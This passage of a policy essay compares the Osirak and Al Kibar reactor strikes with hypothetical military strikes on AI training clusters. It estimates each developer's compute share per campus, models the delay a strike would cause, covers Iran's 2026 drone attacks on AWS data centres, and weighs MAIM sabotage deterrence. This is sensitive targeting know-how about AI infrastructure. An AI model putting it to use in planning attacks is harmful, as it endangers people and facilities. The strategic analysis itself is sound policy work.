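Money is a weaker explanation. Iraq spent more than a billion dollars on enrichment while fighting Iran, but nobody has published what Al Kibar cost or established who paid. Al Majalla cites Ronen Bergman's claims that Iran financed it and that Israeli and American intelligence disagreed about whether Iran knew what it was buying. An Israeli official told The Guardian in 2008 that Iran was to receive some of the plutonium. If Iran did pay, Syria's own poverty need not have stopped a second attempt, and if Iran paid nothing, Syria had already managed to afford one reactor by itself.

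### Could Syria have replaced what North Korea supplied?

The simplest explanation for why Syria stopped is that it could not get another reactor. North Korea had provided most of the design and expertise, and no other country was selling anything similar. According to the Jewish Policy Center, an American research group, North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon was the only one of its type that anyone had built in the 35 years before Al Kibar. The National Interest's *Nukes Denied* describes Syria's programme as rudimentary compared with those of Iran and North Korea.

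Iraq could not replace its reactor either. It failed to buy another and never built the heavy-water reactor it designed. Losing a supplier therefore cannot by itself explain why the two countries behaved differently. If the loss ended Syria's programme, it did so because Syria had no alternative. Iraq moved to enrichment, for which it later found German and Yugoslav suppliers.

There is also evidence that Syria could have tried again. It kept enough fuel for a first core, working pumps, a large stock of graphite and engineers who had seen the reactor being built. North Korea, its supplier, may also have kept helping after the raid, as US officials claimed.

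Rebuilding would still have been slow. Syria had worked on Al Kibar since the early 2000s, and Arms Control Wonk reproduces an account in which CIA director Michael Hayden told Bush that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on reactors for ten years. If a second reactor had taken six years, Syria would have finished it in about 2013, two years after its civil war began.

So Syria might have been able to replace the reactor, but not quickly. It would have needed to import the most important parts and expertise again while other governments were looking for such imports.

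### Did silence help Assad to give up?

Defenders of Israel's secrecy in 2007 can argue that publicity made the difference. Saddam responded with a bigger programme after Begin boasted about the 1981 strike, while Assad let the matter drop after Olmert said nothing. The timing in Iraq fits this argument, since Begin's announcement came before Jafar's release and the new enrichment office.

But Israel announced the raid within a day of the bombing, and the bombing alone could have had the same effect. Saddam explained to Jafar that he needed something to deter Israel. He would have felt that need even if Israel had never admitted the raid, because he would still have known its aircraft could reach Baghdad. He had also spoken of an Arab atomic weapon six years earlier.

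The argument is even weaker for Syria. Public anger can push a ruler into firing missiles, which people can see, but it gives him much less reason to build a reactor they don't know about. Silence probably helped prevent retaliation, but it also left Assad free of inspectors for months. Press reports were comparing the site to Yongbyon shortly after the strike, as the Jewish Policy Center notes, but no government published its evidence until April 2008. That delay would have made it as easy for Assad to restart the program quietly as to give it up quietly.

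Syria's government was also embarrassed in private, despite Israel's silence. A US embassy cable from August 2008, which Al Majalla describes, reported that Syria's leaders had quarreled over whether to break off indirect talks with Israel if Israeli agents had killed Suleiman.

The American disclosure of April 2008 is only a weak test of whether secrecy kept Assad from rebuilding. If it had, exposure should have made him more likely to try, and nobody has found evidence that he did. The test is weak because the disclosure also brought IAEA inspectors to the site within two months, which would have made any new building work much riskier.

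### Surveillance, commitment and civil war

Outsiders monitored Iraq poorly after 1981 because inspectors saw only the sites it declared. Fuhrmann notes that even in the 1991 war, some Iraqi nuclear facilities escaped American bombing partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

Assad had good reason to expect that his enemies would watch him more closely and find a second reactor. *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) reports that in spring 2004 the US National Security Agency noticed an unusual number of telephone calls between Pyongyang and the desert site. Israel then obtained photographs from inside the building, bombed it, and killed the official in charge. However, nobody has published a document showing that Assad reasoned this way, and he did keep a store of fuel, which is far easier to hide than a reactor, hidden from inspectors for the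 rest of his time in power.

There is too little evidence to explain the difference by saying that Saddam wanted a bomb more than Assad did. There is good evidence of what Saddam wanted, but the only evidence that Assad wanted a bomb less is that he stopped, which is the fact to be explained. Assad had taken a great risk to build the reactor before 2007, and what he wanted afterwards is unknown.

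The civil war began three and a half years after the strike, so it cannot explain why Syria did not start rebuilding at first. It helps explain why Syria did not rebuild later, when the government was short of money and lost control of the area around Al Kibar. Iraq, by contrast, began its secret programme while fighting Iran and expanded it throughout the war, but its enemies never took the territory where its scientists worked.

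### What happened in other attacks on nuclear programmes

With two countries and eight factors, we cannot isolate the one that mattered. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have tried to learn more by collecting every known case. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) examines when governments attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons. Its data run from 1941 to 2000, so they include Osirak but not Al Kibar. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) examines whether such attacks work, using 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007.

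Only Osirak and Al Kibar were peacetime strikes. The rest took place during wars or as part of continuing conflicts. They include:

- Allied attacks on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, which Germany needed for its reactor research
- Iran's raid on Osirak in 1980
- Iraq's repeated bombing of the unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr in the 1980s
- American attacks on Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991

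Kreps and Fuhrmann count an attack as a success if it delays the target's ability to build a bomb, even if it doesn't end the programme or reduce the government's desire for a weapon. By this definition, the strike on Osirak could be a success even though Iraq tried harder afterwards, as long as the new effort needed more time to produce a bomb than the original programme would have.

They find that the peacetime strikes caused only modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important plants were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian plant but, by Fuhrmann's account, set back production by only a few months.

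A strike can also cause delay indirectly, by making suppliers reluctant to help. After the Osirak raid, France at first offered to rebuild the reactor with safer fuel but never did, and the raid may be part of the reason. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) uses France as an example of this reluctance, but oversimplifies by saying that France refused to aid Iraq's programme after the raid.

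Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the attacks that delayed programmes came long before a bomb was near, when the legal case for force was weakest, a result they call a paradox. A government that waits for a stronger legal case is likely to face a programme with more facilities and more people who know how to replace them.

#### Attackers choose their targets

The two peacetime strikes, both by Israel, are a very small sample for estimating an average effect. The wartime attacks add less evidence than the same number of attacks on separate targets would, because several hit the same plant. A more serious problem is that governments choose which programmes to attack, and their reasons for choosing also affect what happens next.

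Neither Iraq nor Syria got a bomb, while China, Pakistan and North Korea, which other governments considered attacking but did not, all did. This comparison does not show that the strikes made the whole difference, because the countries that escaped attack were often those where a single strike would have achieved least or had the worst consequences. Iraq and Syria each depended on one unfinished reactor, whereas American officials held back from China and North Korea partly because they expected the military consequences to be too severe.

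Selection can also make strikes look less effective than they are. Fuhrmann and Kreps find that governments are more likely to attack an enemy they have fought before, and more likely to consider attacking a dictatorship. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps' data and reproduced the estimate for past violent conflict (2.845, standard error 1.006), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Governments that have fought the attacker before may also be the most determined to continue after an attack. If so, the same strike might have stopped a less hostile government more easily.

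Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics are less clear about whether fear of retaliation or condemnation deters attackers. They challenge the idea that it does, and argue that a government that feels threatened enough will accept severe consequences. Yet Bush gave the expected reaction as a reason for refusing to bomb Al Kibar, and Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta. With so few attacks in the data, such fears could have influenced many decisions without producing a statistically significant result.

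### Iran after June 2025

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that bombing Iran would work as it had in Syria, because Iran's facilities were scattered, some might be secret, and its own experts could rebuild them. Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

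They did not account for the enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, containing up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten times the agency's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Iran would need to enrich it further for a standard weapon, but most of the enrichment work is already done. Syria's natural uranium was of little use without a reactor, whereas Iran could turn its stock into weapon-grade material in one small plant.

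The agency has not been able to check the stock since. By mid-November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites, and they had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station. They had been due to see a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

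A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) cites a CNN report that Iran was collapsing tunnels and laying mines around its enriched uranium. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in November Iran told the IAEA it would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks.

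Satellites can still photograph much of Iran, but the images cannot establish what a tunnel is for. In *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, Lair (2026) examined images of an underground site that Iran began digging in January and judged it to be a missile base, but warned that it was too early to be confident.

### When does destroying one facility stop a programme?

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer suggests in her policy brief for International Security that the least advanced programmes may be the easiest to stop with a strike. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and have trouble finding suppliers. A state close to making its own fissile material could either stop or speed up, and one that can already make it may speed up.

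Iraq and Syria fit this pattern poorly. Iraq had bought its plants from abroad and had barely begun to use them, yet it carried on. Syria was making its own reactor fuel and planning to reprocess it, yet it apparently stopped. A better guide is how long the government needs to get round the loss:

**delay = the shorter of (time to rebuild, time to finish by another route) − time the bombed facility still needed**

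Al Kibar was within months of starting up, and a replacement might have taken six years. Syria had no other route to a bomb, so the strike set it back by more than five years. The delay to Iraq depends on whether Osirak would ever have supplied a bomb. If the reactor had produced the 2 kilograms of plutonium a year that Iraqi scientists expected, Iraq might have had a bomb in 1986. By enrichment, it might have had one in about 1995, so the raid would have caused a delay of about nine years. If inspectors would have prevented Iraq from using the reactor this way, the raid caused no delay.

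Destroying one facility is therefore likely to have a lasting effect only if the programme has no other way to continue and the owner needs years to replace the facility. The attacker must also keep watching, because a government that can rebuild in secret will eventually make up the lost time.

| Condition | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True bottleneck | Only for plutonium | Yes | No, several plants and an existing stockpile |
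| Slow replacement | Yes, Iraq never replaced the reactor | Yes, perhaps six years | Uncertain |
| No alternative route | No, Iraq turned to enrichment | None known | No, the surviving uranium may need only a small plant |
| Continued observation | Only at declared sites | Yes, mainly by Israel | Satellites and spies, but no inspectors at bombed sites |

These conditions come from the same few cases they explain, so fitting those cases does not show that they would predict the next one. Meeting the conditions also does not make a delay permanent. The Gulf War and the Syrian civil war did much to keep Iraq and Syria from making up the lost time, and Israel could not have counted on either war when it launched the strikes.

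## How much would destroying one AI training cluster set a developer back?

A strike on one training cluster would probably set a leading AI developer back a few months, much less than the five years or more that Syria lost at Al Kibar. The largest developers work at many sites and can copy most of what a training run produces. A developer that kept nearly all its chips in one place would be delayed much longer, because replacing chips was slow in late 2026.

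### What a training run needs

A training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips, usually on one campus, that a developer uses to train a model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. At each step, the chips divide a batch of data between them and work out how the weights should change to improve the model's output. They combine their results, update the weights and start on the next batch. Microsoft's article on its newest data centres, *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, explains that one slow part leaves all the other chips waiting. Chips are therefore of little use for a large run without a very fast network between them.

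A developer that lost a campus also could not put new chips in just any empty data hall, because they need so much electricity and cooling. A single rack draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Older data centres cannot run this equipment without being rebuilt.

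| What the run needs or produces | Nearest counterpart in a reactor programme | After the loss of one campus |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The reactor | Lost there, but the developer has more elsewhere |
| Power and cooling | The pumps and electrical equipment at Al Kibar | Damaged, though the grid connection may survive |
| Fast network | None | Lost there, but intact at other sites |
| Training data | Uranium fuel | Copies survive, and training does not use them up |
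| Code and know-how | Reactor drawings and experience | Survive |
| Research staff | Nuclear scientists | Most work elsewhere |
| Saved progress | Partly irradiated fuel | Survives if the developer copied it to another site |
| Finished weights | Separated plutonium | Survive if the developer copied them to another site |
| Other large sites | A second reactor of similar size, which neither Iraq nor Syria had | Survive |

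Much of the difference is that model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied and kept in several places. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A checkpoint, which saves the progress of a training run, is several times larger because it includes other numbers that training needs, but a developer can still send one to another site regularly. If it did so every day, a strike would destroy at most about a day of completed training.

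An attacker who wants to stop a particular model has to act before the developer copies the finished weights elsewhere. After that, destroying the cluster only reduces the number of copies of the model that the developer can run. The cluster's start-up date matters less than a reactor's, because a working data centre poses no radiation danger.

Code, data and half-trained weights are useless without chips to run them on, just as Syria's uranium was useless without its reactor. But a large developer would still have chips at its other sites.

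### How much compute is on one campus?

The best public figures on computing capacity, or compute, come from the research group Epoch AI. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

The largest AI campus by power capacity in November 2026 was Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI could draw 946 megawatts at its Colossus 2 campus, and OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, could draw 824 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects about one in five of its power estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

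Colossus 2 has the most compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

The setback would depend more on the share of a developer's compute at one campus than on the size of the campus. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five American developers were using in December 2025. Dividing the compute at each developer's largest campus by these totals gives the shares below.

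| Developer | Total compute (H100 equivalents) | Largest site | Compute at that site | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Fairwater Atlanta, shared with Microsoft | 370,000 | Up to 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | New Albany | 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | About 40% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Temple | 170,000 | 17% |
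| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, equal in size | 280,000 each | 46% each |

These shares are rough. Given Epoch's range for Anthropic's total, New Carlisle could hold anywhere between 27 and 56 per cent of it. Meta's share also changed quickly. By mid-January 2026 its Prometheus data centre had 410,000 H100 equivalents, or 41 per cent of Meta's December total, though Prometheus is spread over more than one site.

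Anthropic has probably become a little less dependent on New Carlisle since then. Epoch's figures and forecasts put that campus at about 820,000 H100 equivalents in autumn 2026. But Anthropic also uses a bigger site in Mississippi than it did in 2025, a new one at Ridgeland, and Colossus 1, which it rents from a rival. If it kept everything it had elsewhere, New Carlisle would hold about 36 per cent of its compute, or less if it also uses much of Colossus 2.

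A campus is also much larger than one building. The closest equivalent to a reactor building would be a single building at a site like Abilene. The first one there had the computing power of about 130,000 H100s when it opened in September 2025, which was 7 per cent of OpenAI's total at the end of that year. By November 2026 the whole campus drew about eight times as much power as that building.

Future campuses will be larger. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, and OpenAI has leased a planned 10-gigawatt campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). But developers' total compute is growing too. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year, while OpenAI's total roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If those rates continued, even a record-breaking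 campus would hold a slowly falling share of OpenAI's compute.

### Can a run continue at other sites?

Surviving chips help most if a developer can use them together. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several buildings. Each building trains on its own share of the data, so it can do most of its calculations without waiting for the others. Meta keeps the calculations that need the fastest links within one zone of a building, and only 11.3 per cent of the network traffic passes between buildings.

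Distance makes this harder because longer links are slower and usually carry less data. Meta's buildings are fairly close together, but the company expects its next models to need millions of chips in regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart. It has been testing such setups with spools of fibre up to 500 kilometres long.

Other companies have trained models at more than one site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested a training run for a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fibre so that its sites in Wisconsin, Atlanta and elsewhere can work on one model. It did this mainly because no single place had enough land and power, but the network also helps protect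 it against the loss of a site.

If a training run is spread across several linked sites and all of them must finish each step before the next begins, losing one site stops the run until the developer restarts it from a checkpoint with fewer chips. Google DeepMind has developed a method that avoids this by letting groups of chips work more independently. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes tests in which training continued after whole groups failed, and the groups rejoined when they came back. In simulations with many hardware failures, the system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful training, compared with 27 per cent for the usual method.

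The team also used the method to train a model across four American regions over fairly ordinary network links. That model had only 12 billion weights, and the failures in the tests were artificial. A leading developer could probably restart a run after losing a campus, but there is less evidence that it could continue without a pause.

### How long would replacement take?

Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Much of that time is spent on construction, and Epoch AI estimates that a building starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished. A developer that still had its grid connection, permits and some usable buildings could therefore rebuild faster than it first built, if it could get the chips.

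Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, New Carlisle would cost about $39 billion to replace, roughly 130 times the reported price of Osirak before adjusting for inflation.

Even with enough money, a developer that suddenly needed half a million AI chips in late 2026 would have to wait its turn or persuade someone to let it go first. The chips need fast memory and a specialised packaging process that joins the memory to the processor. The International Energy Agency said in November that shortages of both, along with scarce power equipment and slow grid connections, were limiting the growth of data centres. The market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and firm AI orders were taking up about half of the world's memory capacity.

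Despite these shortages, some companies were getting chips in large numbers. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported in September that SpaceXAI would have about 1.44 million GPUs by the end of the year and was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to run them. The shortage would therefore lengthen the delay most for a developer without powerful backers. A government that considered the lost cluster vital could direct other companies' chips to its owner.

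The developer could also rent replacement computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together use less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). A cloud company that lost a building could offer its tenant space in another, but other customers already use most of that capacity, so some of them would have to give it up.

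### A simple model of the delay

The following model assumes that replacing the lost compute takes 12 months, which is more than the time needed to fit out a finished building and less than the time needed to build a campus from nothing. It also assumes that:

- the run would take 4 months on all the developer's compute
- the strike comes just as the run begins
- the surviving chips can do any part of the work equally well, wherever they are
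- the developer rents nothing extra, and the replacement chips all start work on the same day

If the developer loses 40 per cent of its compute, it continues at 60 per cent of its former speed:

**4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 6.7 months, a delay of about 2.7 months**

It finishes before the replacement arrives, so the replacement time makes no difference. With 90 per cent of its compute gone, the developer would need 40 months to finish on what was left. In the 12 months before the new chips arrive, it does only 1.2 months' worth of work. It then does the remaining 2.8 months' worth at full speed:

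**12 + (4 − 12 × 0.1) = 14.8 months, a delay of 10.8 months**

| Compute lost | Time to finish the run | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (one Abilene building, for OpenAI in 2025) | 4.3 months | 0.3 months |
| 20% | 5 months | 1 month |
| 40% | 6.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 67% | 12 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 14.8 months | 10.8 months |
| 100% | 16 months | 12 months |

At first, the delay grows much faster than the share of compute lost. Losing 40 per cent instead of 20 makes the delay almost three times as long. On the 2025 figures, no developer in Epoch's list could have lost 90 per cent of its compute at one site. SpaceXAI came closest, but it had about that share at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined, so an attacker would have had to destroy both.

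Different assumptions can make the delay much shorter. If the replacement chips arrived at a steady rate over the year, the delay would fall to about 1.7 months for a 40 per cent loss and 5 months for a 90 per cent loss. If the strike came halfway through the run and the developer had saved its progress, a 40 per cent loss would delay it by only 1.3 months. A 90 per cent loss would still delay it by 10.8 months, because the surviving chips would be too slow to finish the second half of the run before the replacements came.

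The developer might also avoid the delay by cutting back on other work. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers and half for research and training. If it had lost 40 per cent of the total, it could in principle have kept all its research and training going by using chips that had been serving customers. It would have had to turn away most of those customers, so a company would probably do this only if its government insisted or it thought the training run was worth more than the lost business.

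Growth would also shorten the setback. If a developer's compute was quadrupling every year and it lost 40 per cent, it would return to its old level in about three months without replacing anything, because its other new sites would keep opening. A year after the strike it would have 3.6 times its pre-strike compute instead of 4 times, and be about a month behind schedule. These figures assume that the expansion was planned for other sites and that shortages did not slow it down.

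However, the 2.7-month estimate covers only one training run. A developer with 40 per cent less compute for a year loses 4.8 months' worth of computing in all. Epoch AI notes that most research compute goes to experiments, not to the final training of a model, and delays to those experiments could hold up the next model as well. Chips from different makers also need different code, so a developer could lose weeks adapting a run to its remaining chips. If those chips were hard to combine, the delay to the run could easily be four or five months.

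Even so, losing one campus probably wouldn't set a developer back several years. The reactor cases suggest several conditions for a lasting effect. One is that the owner has no other way to finish the project, and a cluster clearly fails that condition. This is also a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligent AI, because destroying one cluster would delay most developers only briefly.

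### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran used Shahed drones to strike two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. The commentary calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from putting out fires, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

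Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate data centres that back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the attack put two of the UAE's three zones out of action and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers who had relied on a second zone nearby lost that one too. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

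Recovery took far longer than it would after an ordinary power cut. At the end of April, AWS expected repairs in the UAE to take several more months, and 37 services there were still disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On 15 September, AWS gave up on one of the UAE zones and said it could not restore anything customers had stored only there. By then the Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Some customers lost their data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Others had moved their work to AWS regions elsewhere.

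Iran's Fars news agency said the purpose was to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The American military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks, but nobody has shown that these buildings hosted any of that work. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they did. It suggests that Iran also wanted to disrupt daily life and to punish the Gulf states and American technology companies for the war. These motives fit the choice of target better, since damage to a commercial cloud site was certain to hurt businesses but might not have affected the military.

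About a month after the first attack, another damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate targets, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion campus under construction for OpenAI, but did not attack it. Epoch AI expected the first chips there to start work only in December 2026. Like the two reactors, the campus was a target before it began operating, so destroying it that spring would not have reduced the compute OpenAI was already using.

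The Gulf attacks are weak evidence about a single strike on a training campus. Iran was already fighting the United States, so the American response is not evidence of how a government at peace would react to losing one cluster. Iran was not trying to delay a model and is not reported to have delayed one. AWS's customers also needed continuous service, whereas a training run can stop for a week and restart from a checkpoint.

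The war may also have slowed the recovery as much as the damage did. Amazon had little reason to hurry back to sites within range of Iranian drones when it was spending $220 billion on infrastructure that year and could build elsewhere. A developer rebuilding in Indiana or Texas would probably not face that problem. But the attacks show that a badly damaged data centre can stay out of use for more than six months, even when one of the world's richest companies owns it. They also show that a backup in the same region may not survive, so a developer that kept its only checkpoints on or near its training campus could lose the whole run.

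## Would a strike on one AI cluster stay limited?

A strike on one AI cluster would be less likely to stay limited than either reactor strike, because most of what restrained Iraq and Syria would be absent. The risk of escalation would be greatest in a country with nuclear weapons. It would be smaller in a minor state that hosts a foreign company's chips, but a strike there would usually achieve less.

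### What MAIM proposes

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. They argue that a state with sole control of it could dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone, so they expect rivals to sabotage any project to build it before the project succeeds. In the terms used for the reactors, such sabotage would be a preventive attack.

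Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry most about an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defines as fully autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems build their successors without human researchers. A country that achieved this a few months before its rivals might turn a small lead into an unbeatable one.

The proposal lists increasingly severe actions. The last column below is a judgement based on Al Kibar and is not part of the proposal.

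| Step | What it involves | Could the victim hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learning what a rival is building | Usually |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling training runs or equipment | Often, by blaming a fault |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre or its power supply | With difficulty |
| Physical attack | Destroying data centres | Rarely |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening or attacking things unrelated to AI | No |

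Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect leaders to consider physical attacks only if the earlier steps fail, and think such attacks will probably be unnecessary. They also want companies to build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

After the Al Kibar strike, Israel helped Assad pretend that nothing important had happened. MAIM differs because its purpose is deterrence, and a threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. A government that had spent years threatening to attack AI clusters would be the obvious suspect if one were sabotaged, and a victim that did nothing would seem to have given in. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. That may be true, but it doesn't give the victim a way to save face.

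Some American analysts already want the government to plan for such an attack. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. Its author, Jacob Stokes, thinks the options should include bombing Chinese data centres, according to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea "the height of recklessness".

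### Is the threat believable?

Mazarr and two other researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats this argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hitting one cluster would be much easier, but would usually delay a leading developer by only a few months.

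Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, sets a minimum for a useful attack: it must delay American AI development by at least six months. In the simple delay model, a four-month training run slows in proportion to the compute that the developer loses. A six-month delay would require destroying 60 per cent of it:

**4 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 10 months, a delay of 6 months**

No developer in Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 had that much of its compute on one campus. Even a strike on that scale would leave the other American developers untouched, so the country would lose less than six months. An attack that looks limited is therefore unlikely to achieve much, because the attacker would have to hit many sites to cause a significant delay.

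*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also concludes that delay is a weak deterrent if a government thinks superintelligence will bring it world dominance. The attacker would also have to threaten punishment by attacking targets unrelated to AI. The paper describes war games its author had seen, in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed AI development but never stopped it, though the paper acknowledges that the sample is small.

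Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. Each act of sabotage would show how strongly the attacker objected and force the rival to spend money on protection. If the rival carried on, that would confirm its hostile intentions and justify stronger measures.

This is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but it implies that a strike is less likely to end with one cluster. Olmert wanted the reactor at Al Kibar destroyed, and once it was, he had no reason to bomb anything else there. But a strike meant as a warning is useful only if the victim believes more will follow.

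### Could it start a war?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim can deter the attacker too. In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data centre would be an even greater provocation. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance through AI to the risk of nuclear war.

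Mazarr and his RAND colleagues worried that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence causes these dangers, and that frightened governments would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. They argue that agreed steps, regular talks and inspections would reduce the danger.

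The fear would exist without the doctrine, but announcing a readiness to attack can add to it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how either government could expect the other to attack it as soon as it seems close to success, and decide to strike first.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison has become less encouraging since then. Inspectors still could not account for Iran's enriched uranium that November, a second war began in February 2026, and Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf. Iran is also far weaker than China and, unlike China, has no nuclear weapons.

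Delaney has tried to put numbers on all this. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out effective sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down:

**0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%**

The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack and the United States would not back down. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and they cover every kind of sabotage. Delaney considers missile strikes much less likely than cyberattacks, so the chance of a physical attack must be well below the total for all sabotage.

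### When would an attacker strike?

Israel felt unable to bomb a running reactor, so it had to strike each one before it started up. At Al Kibar, the finished pipeline and pump house showed that startup was close.

The deadline for a training run is the moment when the developer copies the finished weights elsewhere, and nobody outside can see that happen.

| | Reactor | Dangerous training run |
|---|---|---|
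| What an attacker wants to prevent | Plutonium production | An ability that governments have not agreed how to define |
| Outward sign | Cooling system, fuel deliveries | None agreed; power use shows only that the chips are busy |
| Why it becomes too late | Bombing would spread radioactivity | Copies of the weights exist elsewhere |
| Likely warning | Months | Unknown |
| Harmless uses of the site | Few at Al Kibar, more at Osirak | Many, often on the same chips |

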